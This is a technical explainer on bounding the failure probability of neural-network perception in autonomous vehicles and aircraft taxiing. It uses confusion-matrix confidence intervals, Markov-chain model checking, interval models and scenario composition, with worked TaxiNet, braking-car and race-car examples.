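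The union bound holds however the errors in the intervals are related, so it is somewhat pessimistic. Scarbro and Mangal note that engineers can allow each interval a larger share of $\alpha$ if they can justify assuming independence. For fifteen independent bounds, however, each share would rise only from 0.333% to 0.341%.

Published methods divide the error $\alpha$ differently. Cleaveland and colleagues studied a detector that either reports an obstacle or doesn't, so one interval describes each state, and they divide $\alpha$ by the number of states. Scarbro and Mangal divide it among all combinations of state and estimate. Peper and colleagues' published algorithm divides it by the number of possible estimates but not by the number of states. That gives 95% confidence in each state's row separately, but their theorem requires 95% confidence in the whole table. Each of the 1,008 rows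 has up to a 5% chance of containing a wrong interval, so about 50 rows could be wrong on average. Dividing by the number of states as well would fix this, but it would widen the intervals and so weaken the safety result.

The table below shows how the bounds change with the amount of data. The first three columns of percentages give the upper bound on an error that never occurred, when the 5% chance of a wrong bound covers one state, 15 states or 1,008 states. The last column gives the ordinary 95% interval for a single state in which 10% of the images were errors.

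| Images per state | No errors, 1 state | No errors, 15 states | No errors, 1,008 states | 10% errors, 1 state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 5.5% | 9.4% | 4.9–17.6% |
| 740 | 0.40% | 0.77% | 1.3% | 7.9–12.4% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.19% | 0.33% | 8.9–11.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.057% | 0.099% | 9.4–10.6% |

Collecting a hundred times as much data lowers the bound on the rate of an error that was never observed about a hundredfold, but it makes the interval around a 10% error rate only about ten times narrower. Dividing $\alpha$ among 1,008 states instead of using it all for one only about triples the bound.

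The number of images required grows quickly because every state needs its own. If an error never appears in the images, engineers need about 3,000 of them to show with 95% confidence that its rate is at most 0.1% in a single state. To keep 95% confidence across 15 states together, they need 5,700 images per state, or 86,000 in total. For 1,008 states, they need 9,900 per state, or about 10 million in total. Aviation's targets for extremely rare failures are far stricter than 0.1%.

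### Assumptions about the images

The intervals are valid only if:

- the images of each state are independent draws
- their labels are correct
- nobody used them to train or tune the network
- they are representative of what the camera sees in that state

Labels come from a simulator or from a positioning system that has errors. An error of a few centimetres near the boundary between two states puts an image in the wrong row. Suppose the network read six more far-right images as left, but all six were mislabelled and counted in another row. The correct count would be 6 out of 635 instead of 0 out of 629, and the upper bound would be 1.9% instead of 0.48%. Checking only the labels that the network disagrees with makes the problem worse, because it removes label mistakes that raise the measured error rate and keeps those that lower it.

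A network usually does better on images it was trained on, so engineers must count its errors on other images. Those images must also be different from any the engineers used to choose between versions of the network or to adjust anything else. Păsăreanu and colleagues did this when they added a filter to reject doubtful images. They derived the filter's rules from one set of 5,554 images and measured its effect on the separate set of 11,108.

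The requirement for representative images is harder to meet than it looks, because a state in the table covers a range of real positions. Cleaveland and colleagues examined this for a car that brakes when a neural network detects an obstacle. They divided the distance to the obstacle into bins and computed a Clopper–Pearson interval for the detection rate in each. But such an interval covers only the bin's average. In their synthetic example, the chance of detection at distance $x$ metres is

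$$p(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{0.1(x-35)}}$$

so it falls from 62% at 30 m to 50% at 35 m. However many images engineers collect in that 5 m bin, the average will be wrong for a car near either end of it.

Their solution is to fit a smooth logistic regression curve to the whole dataset, predicting the detection rate from the distance. They measure how much the curve rises or falls across each bin and extend that bin's interval by that amount at both ends. The guarantee depends on their unproven assumption that the curve changes at least as much as the real detection rate does.

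The method was tested in the CARLA driving simulator with YOLO11, a widely used object detector, and the car crashed in 330 of 500 runs. The models with extended intervals gave a range that included the observed safety rate at every bin width. Models with unextended intervals did so only for small bins, and models that used plain fractions never did.

Bin size is therefore a compromise, as it is with environment conditions, because small bins contain few images and large ones need a bigger extension. TaxiNet's "far right" is also a bin. If most of its test images come from the edge of the taxiway, but in operation the aircraft usually strays only just into that zone, the row describes positions the aircraft rarely reaches.

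### Frames and runs

Independence is probably the easiest of the four conditions to violate without noticing. A camera can record thousands of frames in a few minutes, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so if the network misreads one, it will probably misread the next.

Suppose engineers record 10 runs of 1,000 frames each and find no errors. Treating the frames as 10,000 independent images gives an upper bound of 0.03% on the error rate at 95% confidence. But suppose also that in one run out of ten, on average, a shadow lies across the picture throughout and the network misreads every frame. The true error rate is then 10%. The chance that none of the 10 recorded runs has the shadow is $0.9^{10}$, or 35%, so the bound is wrong at least 35% of the time, well above the 5% that its confidence level allows.

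For their CARLA models, Cleaveland and colleagues drove a car towards the obstacle 500 times at constant speed and collected 181,000 frames, about one every 0.6 m of each run. A 5 m bin contains roughly 4,300 frames, nearly nine from each run, and their intervals treat every frame as an independent trial. If the detector had made no errors in a bin, the upper bound on its error rate there would be 0.07% if each frame counted as a trial, but 0.6% if each run did.

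The appropriate figure is usually somewhere in between. Statisticians describe it by the *effective sample size*, the number of independent images that would be as informative as the dependent ones. If each run contributes $m$ frames to a state and any two errors in the same run have correlation $\rho$, then $n$ frames are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent images. With $\rho = 0$ the frames are as good as independent, and with $\rho = 1$ only the number of runs matters. At $\rho = 0.5$, the 4,300 frames are worth about 900. The formula is useful for planning, but $\rho$ is itself an estimate, so putting $n_{\text{eff}}$ into the Clopper–Pearson formula no longer gives an exact guarantee.

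The safest approach is to count each run as one sample. For each state, engineers pick one frame at random from every run that passes through it and compute the Clopper–Pearson interval from those frames. This discards most of the data, but the guarantee is exact if the runs are independent. They can also compute the fraction of wrong frames in each run and average the fractions. Clopper–Pearson doesn't apply to fractions, so they use Hoeffding's bound instead, with $n$ as the number of runs. For 500 runs the margin is 6 percentage points, so averaging makes sense only when errors are common or there are many runs.

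A less drastic option is thinning, in which engineers keep only frames far enough apart for their errors to be unrelated. They can check this by testing whether an error in one kept frame makes an error in the next more likely. Thinning works when the cause of errors is brief, such as a flash of glare, but not when cloud cover lasts the whole run, because then errors in even the first and last frames are related.

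A third method, the cluster bootstrap, draws whole runs at random from the dataset, allowing repeats, until it has as many runs as the original. It calculates the error rate across all their frames and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form an approximate interval that reflects the differences between runs. The method needs at least a few dozen runs, and it is useless when the dataset contains no errors, because every resample then has an error rate of zero.

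In a simulator, engineers can avoid the problem by sampling states directly instead of taking them from runs. Peper and colleagues placed their simulated vehicle in each region of the state space and collected the required number of estimates there. For TaxiNet, the equivalent would be to draw a new time of day, cloud type and runway position for every image. The intervals are then valid for single images, but errors in operation can still occur in consecutive images.

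## Computing the chance of failure from the error rates

For each true state, the perception abstraction gives the probability of every estimate. The controller turns an estimate into an action, and the action and the true state together determine the next state. To find the probability of moving from a state $s$ to a state $s'$, engineers add up the probabilities of all the estimates that lead there:

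$$P(s,s') = \sum_{y\,:\,f(s,\pi(y))=s'} p(y\mid s)$$

Here $p(y\mid s)$ is the probability of estimate $y$ in state $s$, $\pi$ is the controller, and $f$ is the dynamics. The result is a *Markov chain*, a model in which the probability of each next state is fixed and depends only on the present state. It no longer contains images or a neural network.

Let $x_k(s)$ be the chance of reaching an unsafe state within $k$ steps from $s$. It is 1 if $s$ is already unsafe. For a safe state, $x_0(s)=0$ and

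$$x_k(s)=\sum_{s'}P(s,s')\,x_{k-1}(s')$$

A probabilistic model checker such as PRISM or Storm takes a description of the chain and a question in formal notation, then does this calculation for every state at once. It does not simulate runs, so its answer has no sampling error. The calculation takes less than a tenth of a second for TaxiNet. The chance of failure depends heavily on the number of steps, and over an unlimited run failure is certain because every state in the TaxiNet chain has some path to it.

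### A car, a pedestrian and a confusion matrix

Roboticists had already used Markov chains to study the effect of sensor errors, but they assumed they knew the error probabilities. Two years before the TaxiNet study, *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) took the probabilities from a classifier's confusion matrix.

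In their example, a car drives along a road divided into 65 cells. The pavement beside cell 57 has a pedestrian, some other object or nothing on it. If there is a pedestrian, the car must stop in cell 56. Otherwise it must not stop there. In either case, it must not stop earlier. At each step a classifier labels what is on the pavement, and the car can change its speed by one cell per step. The label "empty" makes it speed up, "object" makes it slow down to one cell per step, and "pedestrian" switches on a controller that stops the car in cell 56, provided the label stays correct.

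Their illustrative classifier labels a pedestrian correctly 10 times in 15, as an object twice and as empty three times. A car that never exceeds one cell per step can stop in a single step, so only the last label counts and it stops for the pedestrian with probability 10/15, or 67%. A car that starts in the first cell at ten cells per step covers 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 cells while braking, which is exactly the distance to cell 56. It has to slow down at every step. Either "pedestrian" or "object" will do for the first nine labels, but the tenth must be "pedestrian", so the chance of stopping correctly is

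$$\left(\tfrac{12}{15}\right)^9 \times \tfrac{10}{15} \approx 0.089$$

The same classifier therefore gives a 67% chance of stopping in one car and 9% in another. (The paper prints the second figure as 0.895, with the decimal point misplaced.)

The example is also relevant to tuning a detector. *Recall* is the share of real pedestrians that the network labels as pedestrians, and *precision* is, roughly, the share of its "pedestrian" labels that are correct. Raising one usually lowers the other, and designers of safety-critical systems tend to favour recall. Under the formulas that Badithela and colleagues use to build a confusion matrix from recall and precision, the slow car with 95% recall and 70% precision stops for 95% of pedestrians, but also at 20% of empty pavements. With 70% recall and 95% precision, it stops for 70% of pedestrians and at 2% of empty pavements. A later thesis chapter,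 *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements*, concludes that maximising recall might not make the whole system safer. That conclusion depends on the requirement, which treats a needless stop as just as much a violation as driving past a pedestrian. An engineer who weighed the two by the harm they cause might still choose high recall.

*Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2023), a later paper by the same three researchers, changes the confusion matrix in two ways. It uses a separate matrix for each range of distances, because detectors miss distant objects more often. It also replaces labels for individual objects with statements that matter to the car's planner, such as "there is a pedestrian". If three people are waiting and the network detects each independently with probability 80%, it detects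 all three 51% of the time but at least one 99% of the time, and one is enough to make the car stop. Counting errors on the statement directly also removes the need to assume that errors on neighbouring objects are independent. On nuScenes, a public collection of driving scenes, the new matrices gave less pessimistic results for the whole car.

### Two steps with TaxiNet

Păsăreanu and colleagues published their TaxiNet model as a short PRISM program, so its first steps are easy to check by hand. The aircraft starts on the centreline, pointing straight. The network classifies the aircraft's position as centre with probability 0.842, left with 0.010 and right with 0.148. It classifies the heading as straight with probability 0.675, left with 0.304 and right with 0.021.

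Three combinations make the controller go straight. One is the correct reading. The others are "right of the line, pointing left" and "left of the line, pointing right", where the controller expects the aircraft to come back by itself. Their probabilities add up to

$$0.842\times0.675 + 0.148\times0.304 + 0.010\times0.021 = 0.614$$

The same kind of sum gives a probability of 0.121 for a left turn and 0.266 for a right turn. Almost all of the right-turn probability comes from a single mistake, in which the network outputs "centre, pointing left" and the controller corrects a heading error that doesn't exist.

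After a wrong turn, the aircraft is off the line and pointing away from it. In the model, a second turn the same way takes it past the limit of 35 degrees:

| First action | Probability | State afterwards | Chance that the next action breaks the heading limit | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.614 | Centre, straight | 0 | 0 |
| Left | 0.121 | Left, pointing left | 0.00004 | 0.000005 |
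| Right | 0.266 | Right, pointing right | 0.0368 | 0.0098 |

The chance of a heading violation within two steps is therefore about 0.98%, nearly all of it after a mistaken right turn. A single sequence accounts for 95% of this figure. In it, the network outputs "centre, pointing left" twice in a row, first when the aircraft is centred and straight, and then when it is to the right and pointing right.

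The left-hand figure is tiny because the network never classified a left heading as right in 2,101 test images. Replacing that zero with its 95% upper limit of 0.14% would add only about 0.01 percentage points to the total. This helps explain why allowing for unobserved errors barely changed the interval in the one comparison Păsăreanu and colleagues completed, which covered the same property and the same two moves.

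The aircraft needs at least three moves to leave the taxiway. Continuing the sum for one more move gives a 0.9% chance that it has left by then and a 1.7% chance that it has turned too far. After 29 moves, these chances rise to about 21% and 25%. Either failure ends the run in the published program, so the model predicts that about 47% of runs fail.

Longer runs also fail in ways that don't appear in the first two steps. After about ten moves, heading violations most often begin when an aircraft to the left of the line correctly turns right and reaches the centreline pointing right. It then has a 9.5% chance of turning right again because of a misreading. When aircraft leave the taxiway, they almost always do so on the right-hand side, so images of an aircraft on the right, pointing right, would be the most useful to add to the training data.

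### What the calculation inherits from the model

These figures are exact for the model, but the model simplifies the aircraft in several ways.

The model has only fifteen states. In it, two right turns in a row from a straight heading always exceed the 35-degree limit, although a real aircraft that points only slightly right could turn again and stay within it. The model also allows only one next state for each action, but the real outcome depends on where the aircraft is within its zone. Nothing ensures that these approximations make the result too pessimistic rather than too optimistic.

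The model treats errors in position and heading as independent. When the aircraft is to the right and pointing right, the network misreads the position as centre with probability 0.339 and the heading as left with probability 0.107. A second wrong turn to the right depends mostly on both errors occurring in the same image, and the model multiplies their probabilities. If the two rates are correct but the errors are related, the chance of this second turn could be anything from zero to 0.108. The two-step chance of a violation could then be anything from almost zero to 2.9%, rather than the model's 0.98%.

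The chain also draws the error at each step independently, from a table that pools bright and dark images. The most dangerous sequence is the same misreading twice, and a lasting cause such as poor light would make its probability higher than the product of the two error rates.

### Adding uncertainty about the rates

The calculation so far treats the measured fractions as the true rates. The chance of the most dangerous sequence depends on four of these rates, which are how often the network reads the position as centre and how often it reads the heading as left, in each of the two states. If the four confidence intervals are wide enough that, with 95% confidence, all four contain the true rates, the chance of that sequence is between about 0.7% and 1.2%.

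Păsăreanu and colleagues used a program called FACT to do this for the whole model. FACT first replaces each unknown rate with a symbol and derives an algebraic formula for the chance of failure. It then uses the counts in the confusion matrices to find intervals for the symbols, and searches within those intervals for the smallest and largest values of the formula.

The TaxiNet model has 17 independent unknowns, even excluding errors that never occurred, and the formula grows with every step. FACT could not get beyond a horizon of 4 within a two-hour limit. Because the program's step counter starts at 1, a horizon of 4 allows three moves, the fewest in which the aircraft can leave the taxiway. PRISM, using fixed numbers, handled a horizon of 30 almost instantly. The researchers knew of newer software that seemed likely to scale better, but judged it not mature enough for their models.

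FACT also had difficulty with rare events. Its intervals should widen steadily as the confidence level rises from 95% to 99%, but they did not for an event with a probability of around one in a million. The researchers suspected numerical problems in the optimisation software. The problem would matter in practice because aviation safety targets concern events at least as rare.

### Interval Markov models

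An *interval Markov model* avoids the large formula. It keeps an interval for each transition probability and takes the worst values at every step:

$$\bar{x}_k(s)=\max_{P(s,\cdot)}\ \sum_{s'}P(s,s')\,\bar{x}_{k-1}(s')$$

The maximum is over all probabilities that lie within their intervals and add up to 1. The software can find it easily by ranking the next states from most to least dangerous, then giving each in turn as much probability as the intervals allow. Taking the minimum instead gives the best case. The computation takes longer than for an ordinary Markov chain but remains manageable as runs get longer.

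The drawback is that the interval model can give a looser bound than FACT. An error rate that appears in several states, or at several steps, is one number, and FACT treats it as one, but the interval model may use a high value in one place and a low value in another if that makes failure more likely. With the same intervals, its range therefore always contains FACT's range.

Cleaveland and colleagues built such a model for the car that brakes when a neural network detects an obstacle. To account for the coarse states, their model of the controller and dynamics allows each action to lead to any state the real car could reach from anywhere in its current state. The analysis then considers the worst of these possibilities. A model that combines such choices of next state with interval probabilities is called an *interval Markov decision process*.

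For the perception part, they use the extended intervals from the previous section. If $[L_b, U_b]$ is the Clopper–Pearson interval for distance bin $b$ and $LR$ is the fitted logistic regression curve, the extended interval is

$$[\,L_b-\delta_b,\ U_b+\delta_b\,], \qquad \delta_b=\max_{x\in b}LR(x)-\min_{x\in b}LR(x)$$

In the synthetic bin from 30 to 35 m, unlimited data would shrink the original interval to the average detection rate of 56%, but the extended interval would still run from 44% to 68%. The extended interval is twice as wide as the true range because the data determine only the average, and the method allows for the average being at either end of the range.

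Their theorem states that, with the chosen confidence, the true probability of a safe run lies between the minimum and maximum computed from the model. The proof first shows that if every interval contains all the true detection rates in its bin, the model allows the real system's behaviour, so the true probability must lie between those two values. It then uses the union bound to limit the chance that at least one interval is wrong.

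The theorem requires that the model of the controller and dynamics include every possible next state, and that the fitted curve change at least as much as the true detection rate within each bin. Cleaveland and colleagues explain that, in practice, the condition on the curve means the true rates follow some logistic curve. They report that this assumption "has been largely upheld" in their case studies and leave its theory to future work. The model also treats detections as independent given the distance, so the theorem does not cover a car that misses an obstacle for a whole second because of glare.

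### The braking experiments

In the tests, the car starts 50 m from a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and must never come within 5 m of it. When the network detects the obstacle, the controller calculates the time to a collision at the present speed and a warning index, which compares the remaining distance with the braking distance, allowing for a human driver's reaction time of two seconds. The car brakes lightly if one of these falls to its threshold and fully if both do. If the network misses the obstacle, the car doesn't brake in that step.

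The first experiment had no neural network. A simulated detector "saw" the obstacle with a probability that followed a known logistic curve, so the researchers could compare each method with the truth. They tried several ways of modelling perception and varied the width of the bins:

| Perception model | Synthetic detector | YOLO11 in CARLA |
|---|---|---|
| Measured fractions, no intervals | Behaved much like the unextended intervals, with narrower ranges | Never contained the observed safety rate |
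| Intervals without the extension | Contained the observed rate only for very small bins | Valid only for small bins |
| Confidence band of the logistic curve | Almost the same as using the true detection rates | Not valid for small bins |
| Extended intervals | Contained the observed rate at every bin width | Contained it at every bin width |

The first row is the 2023 approach of Badithela and colleagues. It gives a range because the model of the car's movement leaves some choices open. Its failure in CARLA shows that grouping by distance is not enough if the numbers in each bin are treated as exact.

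In CARLA, the detection data came from drives towards a red Toyota Prius at a constant 6 m/s, while the braking runs started at 20 m/s. The braking runs gave a 95% confidence interval of 62% to 70% for the true crash rate, and the range computed from the extended intervals contained all of it.

The third row of the table shows that the confidence band of the logistic curve worked almost perfectly when the true detection rates followed such a curve, and failed in CARLA, where they didn't. The method uses the same kind of curve to extend the intervals, so if YOLO11's detection rate doesn't follow it, the theorem's condition may be false in some bins, even though the final range was correct. The method can probably tolerate some error of this kind, because in the synthetic test the range still contained the observed rate when the researchers used only 70% of the extension.

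The slack widens the ranges, which Cleaveland and colleagues describe as quite conservative for larger bins. A range from "almost always crashes" to "almost never crashes" would satisfy the theorem but be useless to an engineer. The experiments are good evidence that the method allows for large perception errors. However, the system they test crashes in two runs out of three, so they can't show how tight the bounds would be for a system that fails once in a million runs.

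### Sampling whole runs instead

Engineers can skip the table, the states and the Markov chain by running the complete system many times and counting failures. *SAVER* (Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky et al., 2024) presents a Python toolbox that calculates how many runs are needed and what can be concluded from them.

They tested it on a simulated Cessna with a version of TaxiNet. The aircraft starts 5 m from the centreline, pointing 10 degrees off, and taxies 100 m down the runway at 5 m/s. It should then be within 1 m of the centreline in at least 90% of runs. The runs differ only in the random noise added to every pixel of the camera image.

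One of the toolbox's two methods uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. Suppose engineers record the final distance from the centreline in $N$ independent runs. For every distance $d$, they can compare the observed share of runs that end within $d$ with the true probability of ending within $d$. With confidence $1-\beta$, the two differ by no more than $\varepsilon$ at every distance if

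$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\beta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

The formula resembles Hoeffding's bound, but it holds for all distances at once, so engineers can choose $d$ after seeing the results. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.001$, it requires 381 runs, which took two hours.

The aircraft did not meet the requirement. The toolbox then calculated how much the 1 m limit would have to grow. The first method gave a new limit of 1.9 m. The second, called scenario optimisation, needs only 126 runs and takes the largest deviation among them as the new limit, which was 2.25 m.

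At the 1.9 m limit, the *observed* success rate reaches 90%, but the true rate could be 10 percentage points lower, so the runs guarantee only 80%. The 2.25 m limit guarantees a 90% success rate with 99.9% confidence. Fewer runs would have been enough for this guarantee. If the true success rate were 90% or lower, the chance of seeing no failures in 66 runs would be at most $0.9^{66} < 0.001$, so 66 runs without a failure are sufficient.

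Sampling whole runs spares engineers from having to choose states, and the number of runs needed doesn't depend on how many states the system has. Errors within a run can be related in any way, because the simulator reproduces whatever sequence of errors the network makes. Only the runs need to be independent of each other, and engineers can ensure this by drawing the conditions for each run separately.

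The result applies only to the controller, simulator and mix of conditions that produced the runs. The SAVER test used a single starting point, and its requirement concerned only the final position, so the result doesn't show how far the aircraft strayed on the way.

Testing with whole runs also takes many runs when failures are rare. Suppose a failure takes two errors in a row, and a few thousand images of each of the two states show that neither error happens more than 0.1% of the time. A Markov chain multiplies the two error rates and bounds the chance of failure from that sequence at one in a million. Showing the same bound with whole runs at 95% confidence would take about three million runs without a failure.

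The saving comes entirely from assuming that the two errors are independent. If a shadow that causes the first error always causes the second, the true chance of failure could be as high as 0.1%, a thousand times the computed figure. Exposing this mistake by testing whole runs takes far fewer runs than confirming the computed figure would. At a failure rate of 0.1%, 3,000 runs have a 95% chance of including at least one failure. It therefore makes sense to use both methods, as Cleaveland and colleagues did when they checked their computed ranges against 500 braking runs.

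## Combining conditions that change during a run

An aircraft can start taxiing in sunshine and finish under thick cloud. A Markov chain built from one confusion matrix can't represent this change, because it uses the same error rates at every step. Watson and colleagues build a separate chain for each environment condition and join the chains end to end in the order the conditions occur.

The calculation has to carry forward the vehicle's probable position from one scenario to the next, as well as whether it has failed. An aircraft that gets through 20 dark steps may end up far from the centreline, which makes the next 20 steps more dangerous than usual even in good light. Multiplying the scenarios' separate chances of survival would leave out this added danger.

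### Scenario summaries

The method reduces each scenario to a matrix $A$ and a vector $b$. The entry $A(s,s')$ is the chance that a vehicle starting in safe state $s$ gets through the scenario and ends in safe state $s'$. The entry $b(s)$ is the chance that it fails somewhere along the way. Both come from the one-step transition matrix $P_e$ of the chain for condition $e$, multiplied by itself until it covers all $H$ steps:

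$$\begin{bmatrix} A & b \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix} = P_e^{H}$$

The bottom row makes failure permanent, so an aircraft that leaves the taxiway still counts as failed if it returns. For TaxiNet, $A$ is a $15 \times 15$ matrix.

Let the row vector $x$ contain the chance of starting in each state. The chance of failure is then $x \cdot b$, and $xA$ contains the chances of finishing safely in each state. In a sequence of two scenarios, a vehicle fails either during the first or by surviving the first and failing in the second. The summary of the sequence is therefore

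$$\big(A_1A_2,\ \ b_1 + A_1b_2\big)$$

This is again a matrix and a vector, so engineers can add a third scenario in the same way.

Watson and colleagues computed the summaries on an ordinary laptop in 80 seconds for TaxiNet and six minutes for the race car. Joining the summaries then takes almost no time. When they gave PRISM a single sequence of 64 bright scenarios as one long problem, it took eight minutes.

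They illustrate the method with a small system that has two safe states:

$$A=\begin{bmatrix}0.6&0.2\\0.2&0.7\end{bmatrix},\qquad b=\begin{bmatrix}0.2\\0.1\end{bmatrix}$$

From state 1, the system fails with probability 0.2, ends in state 1 with probability 0.6 and ends in state 2 with probability 0.2. Suppose engineers know only that the probabilities of starting in states 1 and 2, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are each at most 0.7. The chance of failure, $0.2x_1 + 0.1x_2$, is highest when $x_1$ is as large as possible, so its maximum is 0.17, at $x_1 = 0.7$ and $x_2 = 0.3$.

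The preprint gives the limit as 0.15, which is too low. A start of (0.5, 0.5) has a failure chance of 0.15, but the stated condition also allows starts with a higher chance of failure. Watson and colleagues repeat the figure in the conference version, and Watson lists no later version. This is probably a slip in the example and not a fault in the method, because the solver they use to check such limits would return (0.7, 0.3) as a counterexample to 0.15.

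If the same scenario happens twice, the failure chances from the two starting states are $b + Ab = (0.34,\ 0.21)$. If the probabilities of starting in each state are (0.7, 0.3), the exact chance of failure is $0.7\times0.34 + 0.3\times0.21 = 0.301$.

### Forward and backward analysis

Engineers can use a summary in two directions. *Forward analysis* starts from a condition on the starting state, such as the limit of 0.7 above, and finds the highest failure chance possible under that condition. Since $x \cdot b$ is a weighted sum, this is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves almost instantly. *Backward analysis* starts from the highest acceptable failure chance $\varepsilon$ and finds the acceptable starting states, which are exactly those with $x \cdot b \le \varepsilon$.

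For TaxiNet, Watson and colleagues ran the forward analysis on pairs of 20-step scenarios. These are the worst-case failure chances over all 40 steps:

| Light in steps 1–20, then 21–40 | At least 90% likely to start centred and straight | At least 90% likely to start within 4.8 m of the centreline |
|---|---|---|
| Bright, bright | 3.0% | 9.9% |
| Bright, dark | 32.3% | 37.1% |
| Dark, bright | 36.8% | 57.0% |
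| Dark, dark | 55.1% | 69.4% |
| Pooled, pooled | 30.7% | 46.2% |

The remaining 10% of the starting probability can be anywhere, so the analysis assumes the worst case. In bright light, an aircraft that starts centred and straight fails within 40 steps 0.9% of the time, while one that starts far right and pointing right fails 22.1% of the time. The first entry in the table is $0.9\times0.9\% + 0.1\times22.1\% = 3.0\%$, and nearly three-quarters of it comes from the 10% assumed to start in the worst case.

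This also explains why dark followed by bright is worse than bright followed by dark. In bright light, a badly placed aircraft usually returns to near the centreline before it gets dark. In the dark, an aircraft that starts far to the right and pointing right fails within 20 steps 82.9% of the time.

The pooled row again understates the risk when the lighting stays the same for many steps. If the light changed only every 20 steps and was dark 57% of the time, roughly the dark share of Boeing's images, the risk in the first column would average about 35% across the four real sequences. The pooled model gives 31%.

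Watson and colleagues also report figures for an aircraft that probably starts far to the right, but they seem to have computed them for the far left. Their worst-case failure rate over 40 dark steps is 61.3%, which is impossible if one of the permitted starts fails 82.9% of the time in the first 20 steps. Their figure for 40 bright steps, 21.5%, matches a far-left start.

The backward analysis is more useful for writing operating rules. With a limit of 5% over 40 bright steps, seven of the fifteen starting states are acceptable: the three on the centreline, and the four one zone to either side where the aircraft is not pointing away from the line. An uncertain start can also meet the limit, for example when there is up to a 19% chance that the aircraft is far right and pointing right, and it is otherwise centred and straight.

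In the dark, no starting state meets a 5% limit on the chance of failure, even over 20 steps. The best one has a 26.5% chance of failure, so lining the aircraft up more carefully can't meet the limit. The engineers would have to improve the network or keep the aircraft from taxiing in the dark.

### Unknown sequences

Often nobody knows when clouds will arrive or how a track will turn. Checking every possible sequence of conditions soon becomes impractical, because even two conditions can produce over a thousand sequences across ten scenarios. Watson and colleagues offer a rule that covers all the sequences at once.

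The rule needs an *invariant*, a condition $\phi$ on the starting probabilities that stays true from one scenario to the next. For every scenario on the list, and every start that satisfies $\phi$, two things must hold:

- the chance of failing during the scenario is at most $\varepsilon$
- the vehicles that survive the scenario are distributed among the states in a way that satisfies $\phi$ again

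Then for any $k$ scenarios from the list, in any order and with any repetitions,

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) \le 1-(1-\varepsilon)^k$$

The proof follows the survivors. After a first scenario with summary $(A_1, b_1)$, their distribution is

$$x' = \frac{xA_1}{1-x\cdot b_1}$$

where the division makes the probabilities add up to 1 again. The chance of surviving two scenarios is $(1-x\cdot b_1)(1-x'\cdot b_2)$. The first factor is at least $1-\varepsilon$ because $x$ satisfies $\phi$, and the second is at least $1-\varepsilon$ because $x'$ does too. Repeating the argument $k$ times gives the rule. The scenarios don't have to be independent of one another, since each factor is already conditional on having survived so far.

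In the two-state example, the condition that neither probability exceeds 0.7 is an invariant. Survivors from the start (0.7, 0.3) are distributed (0.58, 0.42), survivors from the opposite extreme, (0.3, 0.7), are distributed (0.37, 0.63), and every other permitted start gives a distribution between these two. With $\varepsilon = 0.17$, the rule limits the chance of failure over two repetitions to $1-0.83^2 = 0.311$, while the exact worst case is 0.301. The rule's figure is higher because it uses a 17% chance of failure for the second repetition, although survivors of the first have only a 15.8% chance. After ten repetitions the rule gives 84% and the exact calculation gives 80%.

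The preprint's value of 0.15 would give $1-0.85^2 = 0.278$, which is below the true failure chance. An error of two percentage points in the local limit is therefore enough to invalidate the rule's bound.

Watson and colleagues find an invariant by trial and error. They choose a value of $\varepsilon$ and let $\phi$ contain every start whose chance of failure is at most $\varepsilon$ in each scenario. Z3, an automatic solver, then checks whether the survivors always satisfy $\phi$. If they don't, the engineers try a larger $\varepsilon$.

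In the reported tests of the dark scenario alone, which used values in steps of 0.01, the check failed only between 0.27 and 0.30. The passes below that range are worthless because every starting state has at least a 26.5% chance of failure in the dark, so none satisfies the condition and the rule applies to nothing.

The search does produce a usable invariant for bright and dark together at $\varepsilon = 0.306$. The resulting bound holds for any mixture of the two:

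| Number of 20-step scenarios | Bound for any mix of bright and dark | Bound for bright only ($\varepsilon = 0.01$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 51.8% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 83.9% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 97.4% | 9.6% |

A 97% upper bound on the probability of failure after 200 steps is almost useless as a guarantee, but it is that high mostly because the network itself often fails. The published figures imply that an aircraft that starts centred and straight fails in about 51% of runs of 40 dark steps, and the rule's bound for those runs is only slightly higher, at 52%. The bound is much too high only for runs with a lot of bright light, because it has to allow for darkness in every scenario.

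The invariant also requires a more reliable start than the forward analysis did. A centred, straight aircraft has a 30.1% chance of failing in the first dark scenario, so the invariant allows only about a 1% chance that the aircraft is really far right and pointing right. The starts in the first column of the earlier table allow 10%, so the any-order bound doesn't cover all of them. Without the invariant, the bound would cover every start, but $\varepsilon$ would rise to 0.829, the failure chance from the worst state.

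### The race car

Watson and colleagues' second test is the simulated model race car, based on the F1Tenth racing competition. The car moves on a grid and can point in eight directions. At each step the controller turns it one direction left or right or keeps it straight. The car fails if it hits a wall or doesn't finish a segment within 30 steps. If the controller is given the true state and the car starts a segment facing straight ahead, the car always completes the segment and ends it facing straight ahead. Any failure from such a start is therefore due to perception.

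These are the worst-case failure chances for four segments in a row:

| Segments | Probably starts in the middle, facing ahead | Probably starts on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Four left turns | 33.8% | 80.4% |
| Four right turns | 6.9% | 21.3% |
| Four straights | 0% | 0% |
| Right, straight, straight, left | 51.4% | 51.3% |
| Right, straight, straight, right | 6.0% | 20.3% |

Surprisingly, the fourth row shows that one left turn after three easier segments is more dangerous than four left turns in a row. The first three segments account for at most 6 percentage points of the 51.4%, since the last row contains the same three. A car that reaches the left turn this way must then fail it at least 48% of the time, whereas a car that begins its run with a left turn, probably from the middle of the track, fails it at most 34% of the time. The right turn probably leaves the car towards the right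 of the track, a bad place to begin a left turn. The matrix $A$ captures this effect, which a table with one failure rate per segment type would miss.

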